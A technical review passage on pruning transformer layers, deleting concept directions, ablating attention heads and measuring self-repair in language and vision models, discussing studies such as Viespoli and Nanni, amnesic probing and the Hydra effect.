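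The opposing view is that the later layers do necessary work that multiple-choice tests don't measure. Next-token prediction gets steadily worse as more of them are removed, and removing a single one can ruin performance on mathematics or code. Moving the right token from third place to first counts as refinement in these analyses, but it determines what the model writes. Measures of a layer's influence on later layers also can't assess this work, since the last layer has no later layer to influence, however much it changes the output.

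The evidence favours the second view as an account of what existing models need. It doesn't refute the first, because a trained network can need a layer that uses computation inefficiently. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open models and found that deeper ones generally did better, even after controlling for other features that grow with scale. This suggests that extra layers help, but not that they are an efficient use of computation. Removing layers from a trained model can't show whether they are. That would require training shallower and deeper models with the same amount of computation and comparing them on written answers as well as multiple choice.

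## Removing sublayers from vision transformers

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, so errors can't build up from token to token as they can in a language model's written answers. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (Viespoli and Nanni, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the language studies. It applies He and colleagues' procedure, which deletes the sublayers that change the residual stream's direction least, to image models without changing the remaining weights.

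### Five models and four ways to cut them

The models differ in depth, design and training:

- ViT-Base has 12 layers. It learned from ImageNet-21K, a very large labelled collection, and then from ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes.
- DeiT-Base has the same design as ViT-Base but learned from ImageNet-1K alone, with heavily altered copies of the pictures.
- DINOv2-Giant has 40 layers and learned from 142 million images without labels. Its final classifier is a single linear layer, trained on ImageNet-1K afterwards.
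- DINOv3 ViT-Large has 24 layers and learned to imitate a teacher model with about 7 billion parameters. The released version has no classifier.
- SwinV2-Base has 24 layers in four stages. Its attention works within small windows of the picture, and neighbouring patches merge between stages.

Viespoli and Nanni computed the cosine scores from 512 unlabelled images, averaging over all tokens. In three separate strategies, they removed the lowest-scoring whole layers, attention sublayers or feed-forward sublayers. In a fourth, joint removal, they ranked both kinds of sublayer together and removed the lowest-scoring ones.

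### Accuracy with the original classifier

The first test used the 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images and left out DINOv3. Removing whole layers gave these accuracies:

| Whole layers removed | ViT-Base (12 layers) | DeiT-Base (12 layers) | DINOv2 (40 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3% | 81.8% | 86.5% |
| 2 | 59.6% | 79.2% | 86.5% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 72.2% | 86.5% |

Removing a single layer lowered ViT-Base's score by 7 points. DINOv2 still scored 85.7% with eight layers removed and 81.1% with 12 removed, but fell to 65.1% with 16 removed.

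Depth can't be the whole reason for the difference, because DeiT-Base is as shallow as ViT-Base and lost much less accuracy. Training and the choice of layers also seem to matter, the latter particularly in the small models. When Viespoli and Nanni recomputed the scores on 500 other training images, the accuracy of ViT-Base with two layers removed rose from 59.6% to 66.6%, while that of DeiT-Base with five removed fell from 67.8% to 54.4%.

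Of the models tested, SwinV2 lost the least accuracy when attention sublayers were removed. It kept 96.2% of its original accuracy without eight of them, which were in layers 16 to 22 and layer 24 according to the published scores. Its accuracy therefore depends little on attention in its last nine layers, at least while layer 23 keeps its attention sublayer. Joint removal of 16 sublayers reduced its accuracy from 84.7% to 71.7%.

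### Why removing whole layers did less damage

DINOv2 kept 98.4% of its accuracy without ten whole layers, but only 83.7% without ten attention sublayers and 89.5% without ten feed-forward sublayers. Viespoli and Nanni call this counterintuitive, since removing a layer removes both of its sublayers, but they don't test an explanation.

The published scores show that the ten whole layers removed were layers 3 to 11 and layer 39, while the ten attention sublayers and ten feed-forward sublayers all came from layers 31 to 40. The experiment therefore mostly compares removing early layers with removing late sublayers, and can't show how removing one sublayer differs from removing both at the same depth.

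After an early removal, most of the network still processes the altered stream and may correct some of the damage, whereas a change in the last ten layers reaches the final classifier almost directly. To test this conjecture, an experimenter could remove attention alone from layers 3 to 11 and layer 39, and both sublayers from layers 31 to 40.

The two sublayers of a layer may also partly cancel each other. Suppose attention adds 5 along some direction and the feed-forward sublayer then adds −4.5. Removing both changes the stream by only 0.5, while removing attention alone changes it by 5 if the feed-forward output stays the same. The scores show signs of cancellation in DINOv2's early layers. In the third layer, the average cosine between input and output was 0.571 for attention and 0.258 for the feed-forward sublayer, but 0.982 for the whole layer. This might explain why the ranking of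 whole layers favoured early ones. Cancellation can't explain the damage from removing late attention, because the scores show little sign of it there.

The scores are also inconsistent. In the last layer of DINOv3, the cosine is 0.997 for attention, 0.999 for the feed-forward sublayer and 0.135 for the whole layer. The first two correspond to turns of about 4 and 3 degrees, which can't add up to the 82 degrees that the third implies. The figures for DINOv2's third layer also conflict, because its two sublayer values limit the whole-layer value to about 0.95. Some of these numbers must measure something other than the change in the stream across each step. If the sublayer scores are wrong, the rankings may have led to the removal of sublayers that the DINO models needed, which would make removing sublayers look more harmful than it is.

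### The same altered networks with a new classifier

Removing attention from layers 31 to 40 of DINOv2 is an example of removal from layer $k$ upward, with $k = 31$. The model lost accuracy, which means the representation had not settled by the end of layer 30, though part of the loss could come from the classifier.

Training fitted the final classifier to the vector $h$ that the intact network produces. Removing sublayers changes this vector to $h'$, but the classifier's weights stay the same. Suppose that along one direction, pictures of cats are at −1 and pictures of dogs at +1, and the classifier's threshold is 0. If a removal shifts every picture by +3, cats move to 2 and dogs to 4. The old classifier then labels every picture a dog, while a new one with its threshold at 3 makes no mistakes. The class is as decodable as before, but the old classifier no longer fits the representation.

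In their second test, Viespoli and Nanni used 12 other datasets with 3 to 44 classes each, including everyday objects, satellite images, tree bark, plankton and pictures from inside the larynx. For each altered network, they froze all the remaining weights and replaced the classifier with a new linear one, trained for five passes through the training images. This amounts to a linear probe on the altered network's output.

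| Network | ImageNet-1K, original classifier | Mean of 12 other datasets, new classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, intact | 80.3% | 79.3% |
| ViT-Base without 4 layers | 3.3% | 77.3% |
| SwinV2, intact | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| SwinV2 without 16 sublayers (joint) | 71.7% | 82.9% |
| DINOv2, intact | 86.5% | 82.0% |
| DINOv2 without 16 layers | 65.1% | 81.0% |

ViT-Base shows the sharpest contrast. With four layers removed, it misclassified nearly every ImageNet picture, but new classifiers trained on the same altered network came within about two points of the intact network's average. The removal therefore can't have destroyed the network's ability to tell pictures apart. Much of the drop in ImageNet accuracy probably came from a mismatch between the altered vectors and the original classifier.

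How much is hard to say, because the two tests use different datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many fine distinctions, and a coarser representation may be enough to separate 44 classes or fewer. Training a new classifier on ImageNet itself for each altered network would settle the question, but Viespoli and Nanni didn't do this.

A related comparison on ImageNet used TOAST, a method that replaces neighbouring layers with a fitted linear map and keeps the original classifier. With four layers of ViT-Base replaced, the better version of TOAST scored 21.8%, compared with 3.3% for plain removal. With 16 layers of DINOv2 replaced, it scored 74.4%, compared with 65.1% for plain removal. In DeiT-Base it did worse than plain removal of four layers (58.8% against 72.2%), perhaps because it can only replace neighbouring layers. A linear correction can therefore undo some of the damage, but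 21.8% is still far below ViT-Base's original 80.3%. Either a linear map can't repair all of the loss on ImageNet, or a map inside the network works less well than a new classifier.

The most extreme result came from joint removal in DINOv2, where the median accuracy across the 12 datasets was still 98.0% of the intact model's after 40 of the 80 sublayers were removed. The scores show that those 40 were every feed-forward sublayer from layer 20 upward and every attention sublayer from layer 22 upward. Nothing remained above layer 21, so the new classifiers took their input from the stream about halfway up the model. For most of these tasks, the class could be decoded almost as well there as at the top. As with the probes on BERT, this doesn't show that DINOv2 with its own classifier could do without the upper half.

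The short training also makes the altered networks look better relative to the intact ones. On the smallest dataset, 300 images of breast tumours in three grades, the new classifier on the intact DINOv2 gave every test image the same grade and scored 41.7%. With eight feed-forward sublayers removed, the score was 85.0%. This one dataset noticeably raises the averages for altered versions of DINOv2, though it affects the median less. After longer training on more images, DINOv2 scored 89.8% on tree bark without 40 sublayers and 90.7% intact. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on a badly trained baseline.

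Removing 12 whole layers from DINOv2 produced no statistically significant change across the 12 datasets, but a real loss is still possible, because the 90% confidence interval for the typical change ran from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.4. For eight layers, the interval was narrow enough to rule out a loss of 2 points.

DINOv3 was the exception. Removing four attention sublayers lowered its mean accuracy from 84.9% to 67.6%, even with new classifiers. Viespoli and Nanni suggest that training a small model to imitate a much larger one leaves it little spare capacity, but they tested only one such model and call this a hypothesis. Another possible reason is that the inconsistent scores produced a faulty ranking, which may have led to important sublayers being removed. Joint removal kept accuracy at 81.0% even with eight sublayers gone, so the choice of which sublayers to remove mattered.

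### Early layers in models that reconstruct scenes

Most of the whole layers that could be removed from DINOv2 were in its lower third, whereas language models usually tolerate the removal of higher layers. In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) also found redundancy in the early layers of another kind of image model. VGGT, π³ and VGGT-Ω use several photographs of a scene to estimate its three-dimensional shape and where the cameras were. An image encoder first processes the photographs, and then a stack of 36 or 48 layers, called the aggregator, combines information within and across them.

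The researchers deleted every run of consecutive layers from each aggregator, one run at a time. A 48-layer aggregator has $48 \times 49 / 2 = 1{,}176$ such runs, and the three models together have 3,018. They measured seven kinds of error on two indoor and two outdoor datasets. Deleting layers did little damage in two regions, a broad one among the early layers and a narrower one near the end. Deleting runs that included the layers in between did more damage. The pattern held for all three models, for indoor and outdoor scenes, and for errors in both camera position and shape. Since the study measured the effect of deleting every run, this pattern doesn't depend on a similarity score.

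Removing one run from each region did about as much damage as the two separate removals added together, so these regions probably don't act as substitutes for each other. But when the early deletion reached the edge of its region, removing parts of the late region did more damage.

Zhang and colleagues also repaired the mismatch that a deletion creates. Let $X$ hold the token vectors entering a deleted run and $Y$ the vectors that leave it in the intact model. They put in place of the run a matrix $W$ that minimises

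$$\lVert XW - Y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - I \rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps $W$ close to the identity matrix $I$, which would leave the vectors unchanged. In VGGT and VGGT-Ω, a few special tokens carry information about the cameras, and fitting a separate matrix for them usually helped.

Replacing 18 of VGGT-Ω's 48 aggregator layers with these maps raised the average error in camera position only from 0.31 to 0.33 metres and left the main shape error at 1.11 metres. In the original VGGT, removing 10 layers raised the position error from 0.90 to 1.12 metres. These results support the mismatch explanation more directly than the new classifiers do, because the tasks and the parts that produce the final estimates stay the same. But as with healing in language models, a good repair doesn't show that the deleted layers did nothing, because the map may replace part of their computation.

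The original VGGT's image encoder is a DINOv2 model, so the first aggregator layer receives features that a whole transformer has already processed. The "early" aggregator layers are therefore well inside the network, counting from the pixels. Good features from the encoder may be why the first aggregator layers add so little, but Zhang and colleagues do not establish the cause.

### The same attention at fewer depths

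Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* that an image model can learn to work without much of its early attention. They looked for attention sublayers in DeiT-Base whose removal hardly changed the entropy of the final output, which they estimated from how much its features vary. They then gradually removed those sublayers over 300 passes through the training data. Accuracy stayed at 81.8% without attention in layers 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and was 81.5% without half of the attention sublayers. The other weights adapted during training, so this doesn't show that the original DeiT-Base could work without those sublayers.

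Druzhinin (2026), in *Path-Conditioned Attention Mobility*, asks whether an attention head that a model needs has to run at its original depth. The experiments used SegFormer-B5, which labels every pixel of an image, to separate people from the background. The third of its four stages has 40 layers and 200 attention heads. Druzhinin first removed 80 heads, leaving 120 spread over all 40 layers, and then moved heads by up to four layers so that the same 120 ran in only 20 layers. The feed-forward sublayers stayed where they were.

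After three rounds of training for the moved heads and the feed-forward sublayers just before them, the model scored 0.9607 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. A control with its heads still spread over 40 layers received matching training and scored 0.9604. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.0005 to 0.0010, so the rearrangement did not measurably lower the score. A model with the heads packed into 10 layers scored 0.0013 below its control.

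Moving the heads worked only if they kept the normalisation and downsampling steps of their original layer. In a 10-layer version, using the new layer's steps instead lowered the score by 0.023, far more than any change in the number of layers did. So a head's function depends on both its own weights and how the network prepares its input.

This complicates the idea that attention has to happen at one particular layer. Removing a head can't show whether it would work as well three layers later. A depth estimate from ablation may therefore identify where a trained model happens to do something that it could do at any of a range of layers. Druzhinin's evidence is limited to one model, one easy task and evaluation images that the researcher had looked at repeatedly during development. Even removing 120 of the 200 heads without retraining lowered the score by less than 0.002, so the task may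 be too easy to reveal much damage.

### Which language-model patterns carry over

Image models can often do without attention in their upper layers too, but less reliably than language models. SwinV2 lost only 3.8% of its accuracy when a third of its attention sublayers were removed, nearly all of them from its last nine layers. DINOv2 lost 16.3% without the last quarter of its attention sublayers. The language models that He and colleagues tested lost half a point or less with about the same proportion removed, but their tests used multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which are less demanding than choosing among 1,000 image classes.

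The rule that removing attention does less damage than removing feed-forward sublayers doesn't carry over to vision transformers. Viespoli and Nanni removed either attention or the feed-forward sublayers from the same ten layers of DINOv2, which makes the comparison fair. Removing attention did more damage, although attention had the lower importance scores. In DeiT-Base, ranking both kinds together by importance score removed 11 of the 12 feed-forward sublayers before any attention. We can't infer much from that order alone about how much DeiT-Base needs either kind, but it shows that the score doesn't consistently rank attention as less important.

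Viespoli and Nanni also conclude that removing whole layers is relatively safe in DINOv2 and harmful in language models, but their rankings differ in depth, which weakens the comparison. A more interesting contrast with language models is that DINOv2's removable layers come early, and results for the VGGT family give this some support. But SwinV2's scores are highest for the early layers and lowest for the later ones, much as in a language model, so early redundancy isn't a general property of image models.

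Choosing which layers to remove by score worked clearly better than choosing at random in ViT-Base and SwinV2, as it did in language models. With new classifiers on five of the datasets, random removal lowered these two models' performance by 7 to 13 points on average, while removal by score lowered it by at most 5. In DINOv2, the gap between the two methods averaged only 2.1 points and wasn't statistically significant. Viespoli and Nanni conclude that DINOv2's redundancy is spread across many layers, so the number removed matters more than which ones. That may hold only when a new classifier can adapt to the change. With the original classifier, removing the ten attention sublayers gave a very different result from removing the ten whole layers, and those two sets came from opposite ends of the network.

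## Testing whether a representation found at a layer is used

Deleting a sublayer removes everything it adds to the residual stream, so this method can't show whether the network uses one particular concept at that depth. To test that, researchers try to delete only the concept. They find the direction that separates two classes of input at layer $k$, remove it from the stream, run the later layers as usual, and check whether accuracy falls. Tigges and colleagues removed sentiment from Pythia this way, and Henry used the same operation to test the concept allocation zones. The deletion often fails to remove the concept, so researchers must check whether it did before interpreting the result.

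### Deleting a direction

Let $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ be the mean vectors of the two classes at layer $k$. The direction that separates them, scaled to length 1, is $v = (\bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B)/\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert$. Some researchers use the weight vector of a linear probe instead. Either way, they replace each vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

The number $h \cdot v$ measures how far $h$ extends along $v$. Subtracting $(h \cdot v)v$ from $h$ leaves only the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$.

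Suppose the stream has just two entries, favourable reviews average $(4, 5)$ and unfavourable ones average $(1, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. For the favourable mean, $h \cdot v = 6.4$ and

$$h' = (4, 5) - 6.4\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, -0.12).$$

For the unfavourable mean, $h \cdot v = 1.4$ and $h'$ is again $(0.16, -0.12)$, so the two means coincide. A single favourable review at $(5, 4)$ moves to $(1.28, -0.96)$. It still differs from the average review, but only in the direction perpendicular to $v$.

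Like zero ablation, this can give the later layers an unfamiliar input, because the class means were at 6.4 and 1.4 along $v$ and now every review is at 0. Setting every review to the midpoint, 3.9, would remove the same distinction with less disturbance.

### Copies that survive the deletion

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why deleting a probe's direction can leave the concept in place. Suppose a layer stores a concept $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. A probe that uses only the first entry has the direction $(1, 0)$, and deleting that direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can recover $y$. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers used the first entry, even though the layer still contains $y$. If they used the second entry, accuracy holds even though the model depends on $y$. The effect of the deletion on accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the concept.

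Jiang found this in small networks trained on formal tasks. In a four-layer transformer that tracked the nesting depth of brackets, a probe on the first layer was always right. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, the model lost close to a third of its accuracy, yet a newly trained probe was still always right. Jiang therefore recommends training a new probe after every deletion, before interpreting any change in accuracy.

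Deleting the difference between the class means works better. In the example with two copies, the means differ along $(1, 1)$, so deleting that direction removes both copies. More generally, suppose both classes have the same mean $\mu$ after the deletion. The usual probe loss $\ell$ is convex in the probe's score, so for each class

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta \cdot h + b,\ y) \mid y\big] \ \ge\ \ell(\theta \cdot \mu + b,\ y).$$

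The right-hand side is the loss from giving every input the same score, so no linear probe can achieve a lower loss on those data than a constant guess. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes removal methods of this kind. After removal, a concept can still be encoded non-linearly.

Some published null results need Jiang's check. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) deleted probe directions from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models while the models judged the quality of answers. The models' performance barely changed, which the paper takes as evidence that they don't use the features the probes found. But the models may have used the same information along other directions.

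### Amnesic probing

In an older method, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020, *Amnesic Probing*) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's vectors, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until new classifiers did no better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

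These are their results for BERT's last layer when the words were visible in the input. The intact model identified about 94% of them.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Commonest label | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 classes) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
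| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much the model relied on a property. The rank correlation between the two was 0.085, though with six properties that is weak evidence of no relationship. The number of directions removed also varied widely, from 22 for phrase ends to 738 of the 768 for grammatical relations, where removing random directions did nearly as much harm. Phrase boundaries are a clearer example, because a probe could decode them well but removing them did no damage.

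That only shows that the final classifier didn't need phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers, this time hiding the word that BERT had to predict. Removing phrase ends hurt performance most at layer 6. Removing the 12-class part of speech hurt it most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode this property accurately only towards the last layers. When the word was visible, probes could decode its part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information hurt performance most at layer 11, where performance fell 41 points more than with random removal.

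Later layers can also rebuild what an experimenter removes. With the word visible, removing part of speech from one of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of new probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. Removing it in the second half lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The later layers presumably turned non-linear traces of the property back into a linear form. This resembles self-repair, so a small loss after an early removal doesn't show that the model doesn't use the concept.

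Jiang repeated the test on networks that track whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. Deleting one direction had little effect. In the four-layer transformer, repeated deletion removed 94.5% of the model's advantage over guessing, while deleting the same number of random directions removed 0.1%. The model was using the representation, but the first deletion removed too little of it to show this.

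### Sentiment and grammatical number in newer models

The closest recent counterpart for sentiment is *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026). Khan, Ather and colleagues studied layer 14 of the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and layer 18 of the one with 3 billion. They computed eight directions from texts labelled with eight emotions, such as joy and anger. These directions span a seven-dimensional subspace, which contained between 41% and 67% of the direction that separates favourable from unfavourable texts, depending on the model and dataset.

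On tweets, probes that used only the eight emotion scores identified sentiment with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger. Deleting the whole subspace lowered the smaller model's own accuracy from 87.2% to 77.8% and the larger model's from 87.5% to 77.8%. On sentences from film reviews, accuracy fell by 1.5 points in the smaller model and 4.2 in the larger. The models evidently kept enough information to classify most texts, which is unsurprising because at least a third of the sentiment direction lay outside the deleted subspace.

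Deleting seven random dimensions lowered the score on tweets by less than a point, but it also changed the vectors much less than the emotion deletion did. Khan, Ather and colleagues therefore scaled down the emotion deletion until it changed the vectors as much as the random one. The scaled-down deletion still lowered the score by 2.4 points more than random deletion in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models and was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

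This comparison makes the changes equal in size, but it no longer tests removal, because the scaled version left roughly 60% of the emotion component in place in the smaller model and 80% in the larger, judging by the average changes. Jiang's control avoids this problem by keeping the full deletion and choosing random directions along which the vectors vary about as much. The tweet results show that the later layers are sensitive to these directions, but only roughly indicate how much the models rely on sentiment there.

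A probe and a model can also rely on different features for the same concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) split the activity of Llama-3.2-1B into features and traced which ones contributed to a probe's prediction and which to the model's output. For all four concepts tested, including sentiment, removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed none of the outputs, which shows that part of what makes a concept decodable can be irrelevant to the model's answer. Removing the features that mattered only to the output changed every output, but this result is less informative because the way the paper chose those features nearly guaranteed it.

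The test must also measure the model's own answer. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports the accuracy of a separate classifier, trained on the intact vectors at the layer where a sentiment axis was then deleted. Deleting the axis lowered this accuracy by 5 to 37 points in three language models, compared with at most 0.88 for random directions. The drop shows that the classifier depended on the axis, but it doesn't show whether the model did.

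Models may encode singular and plural differently. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) found features in Pythia-70M that make the model produce plural verbs such as "are" after "the men in the park". The corresponding singular features worked less well, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. If so, deleting the plural feature would make the model treat every noun as singular, and accuracy would fall only on plural sentences. Researchers should report accuracy for each class separately, because a test set with few plurals would make the feature look unimportant.

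### Removing repetition heads

Accuracy can also fall while the representation stays intact. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave language models sequences such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", where the next word should be "risk". The sequences followed eight abstract patterns, and each prompt began with three solved examples. They looked for attention heads whose outputs resembled human brain recordings from the same task. Among the 20 closest matches in Llama-3.1-70B, one group, which they called repetition heads, attended mainly to repeated items. Another group, which they called novelty heads, attended to the item that appears only once.

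Pinier and colleagues also gave each head a concept score, which is high if the head's outputs are similar for sequences with the same pattern, even when the words or answer format differ. Heads with high repetition scores tended to have high concept scores and lay in similar layers, so the repetition heads might have been building the representation of the pattern. To test this, they zero-ablated the 130 strongest repetition heads, in layers 16 to 35, and examined 73 of the top concept heads from layer 34 upward.

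Accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions fell from 70.5% to 65.0%. The measure of the concept representation, which compares how a head arranges the same kinds of sequence in two answer formats, rose from 0.401 to 0.427, so the representation did not weaken. The controls were five random sets of 25 heads, a size chosen to lower the probability of the right answer by a similar amount, and 130 novelty heads from similar layers.

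| Heads removed | Change in accuracy | Change in concept measure |
|---|---|---|
| 130 repetition heads | −5.5 points | +0.026 |
| 25 random heads (average of five sets) | −3.8 points | −0.017 |
| 130 novelty heads | −15.0 points | −0.060 |

A classifier trained on the intact concept heads still identified the pattern in 100% of cases under every condition, even when the model's accuracy fell by 15 points. This result adds little because the classifier can't detect partial damage. The concept measure did fall in the controls, which makes its stability after repetition heads were removed more convincing.

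The repetition heads therefore don't seem to be necessary for the pattern representation, although other heads could have compensated for their removal. Their contribution to accuracy was also small. Removing only 25 randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy by 0 to 8.5 points, depending on the set. The experiment removed heads rather than the concept, so it can't show whether the model uses the representation that remained.

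In a second, more direct test, Pinier and colleagues removed heads from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, in order of the heads' concept scores. At its worst, this lowered accuracy by an average of 20.7 points more than random removal. Removing heads in order of their estimated effect on the right answer did about twice as much damage, 42.6 points, with fewer heads removed. Heads that represent the pattern well therefore affect the answer, but it depends more on other heads.

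Random controls need to match the removed heads in layer as well as number. Removing the 800 heads that best fitted the novelty profile left Llama-3.1-70B at 63.5%, well above the result for removing 800 random heads. But removing only 130 novelty heads from the same layers as the repetition heads left it at about 55%. The most likely reason is that heads in those layers matter more, whatever they attend to. The random controls in the 17-model comparison matched only the number of heads.

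### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the layer where a fact appears to be stored is the best place to change it, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's embeddings, restores the original feed-forward outputs in a few layers, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They then edited one feed-forward weight matrix so that the model would give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

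Tracing a fact to a layer did not predict that editing there would work better. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Average edit success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model recover the right answer from a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as tracing itself.

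Their explanation is that tracing shows where the intact model carries the information, while editing shows where a change can override it. In a residual stream, many layers can add a vector strong enough to do that. The tracing results can therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to editing, and a successful edit at a layer isn't evidence that the fact was stored there.

Jiang found a similar mismatch between probing and deletion. In a 12-layer Pythia model fine-tuned to track bracket depth, probes were most accurate at layer 11, but deleting a probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. In a 24-layer version, probe accuracy peaked at layer 22 and damage at layer 9. The exact layers are uncertain because the damage varied greatly between training runs and each deletion removed only one direction.

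### Choosing a layer to monitor or steer

Monitoring requires the property to be decodable, so several layers may work equally well. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe could distinguish two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, largely because the tasks used different words. The causal effect was concentrated at layer 5, but the probe's accuracy could not show this because it was the same at every layer.

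The effect of steering (adding a direction to the residual stream to change the output) depends on the token as well as the layer. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as which month comes four months after January. Shifting the starting month's vector towards another month changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, while shifting the last token's vector towards another answer worked mainly in the last third. A steering vector that fails at one layer may therefore fail only because it was added at the wrong token.

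The most direct way to choose a layer is to try the intervention at each one, compare its effect with that of random directions of the same length, and confirm the best layer on new prompts. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used this effect-based method to choose layers for subject–verb agreement in models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-32B.

Probe accuracy is a poor guide even for choosing which direction to test. Khan, Ather and colleagues made two versions of their emotion directions, removing the main component of neutral text from one. In the larger Qwen model, probes on the two versions were about equally accurate on tweets (90.7% and 90.1%). The researchers then combined each version into a single favourable–unfavourable direction and added it at 5% of the vectors' length. The cleaned version shifted the margin between the two labels by 1.21, while the original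 shifted it by only 0.28, less than the strongest of 50 random directions.

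## Self-repair after a component is removed

Accuracy dropped slightly when Pinier and colleagues removed repetition heads, but that result doesn't show whether other heads made up for them. Accuracy can survive an ablation for three reasons: the component was idle, another component was already doing the same work, or later components changed their output after the removal and restored part of what was lost. Only the third is self-repair. To tell them apart, a researcher has to measure how much each component adds to the answer's score before and after the removal.

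### Direct and total effect

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs and the final classifier is linear, so an answer's score is a sum of one term per component, provided the final normalisation keeps the same scale. A component's direct contribution to the score of answer $y$ is $w_y \cdot c / S$, where $c$ is the component's output at the last token, $w_y$ is the final classifier's weights for $y$, and $S$ is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream.

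The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the score when only this term changes and every other component's output stays as it was. The total effect is the change when later components recompute their outputs from the altered stream, as they do in an ordinary ablation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the difference between the two:

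$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta s_{\text{total}} - \Delta s_{\text{direct}}.$$

Suppose an attention sublayer adds 2.0 to the correct answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6. Self-repair is then $-0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4$, so later components make up for 70% of the removed contribution.

If the correct answer originally leads by 3.0 and the other scores don't change, the answer stays right in all three cases:

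| Why accuracy survives | Sublayer's contribution | Drop in score | Recovered later | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sublayer was idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Other components already supplied enough | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Self-repair | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The 1.4 is a net figure. Some later components might have added 2.0 while others, which relied on the missing output, added 0.6 less.

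The measure also works poorly for early layers. An attention sublayer that adds information about "not" to the vector for "good" has no direct effect on the score at the last token, because it writes to a different position. If removing it makes the answer wrong, the formula gives a negative number, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. If two early sublayers both add this information and later layers need only one copy, removing just one has no direct or total effect, so both seem to contribute nothing.

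### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects throughout a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". At the last token, they tracked the score of the word the intact model ranked first.

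The researchers applied resample ablation to one attention or feed-forward sublayer at a time. Individual replacements gave noisy results, so they used 15 for each prompt. They expected the effect of removing a sublayer to be at least as large as its direct contribution, because the removal could also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the effect was smaller.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention in layer 18, which strongly supported the leading word. Attention in layer 20 then contributed much more, while the contributions of the other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

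Late feed-forward sublayers also restored part of the score. Many of them lowered the leading word's score in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. For example, if attention adds 2.0 and a later feed-forward sublayer subtracts 0.8 in response, removing the attention also removes the subtraction, so the total loss is only 1.2.

A simple model in the paper shows why it matters which of these happens. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is an early component's contribution and $f$ is a later one's. If $f$ always equals $-x$, the later component cancels the early one's contribution, and the output is zero whether or not the early component is removed. If $f$ is zero while the early component is intact and takes on $x$'s original value once that component is removed, the output stays the same because the later component replaces the early one. Removing the early component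 has no total effect in either case, although $x$ determined the output only in the second.

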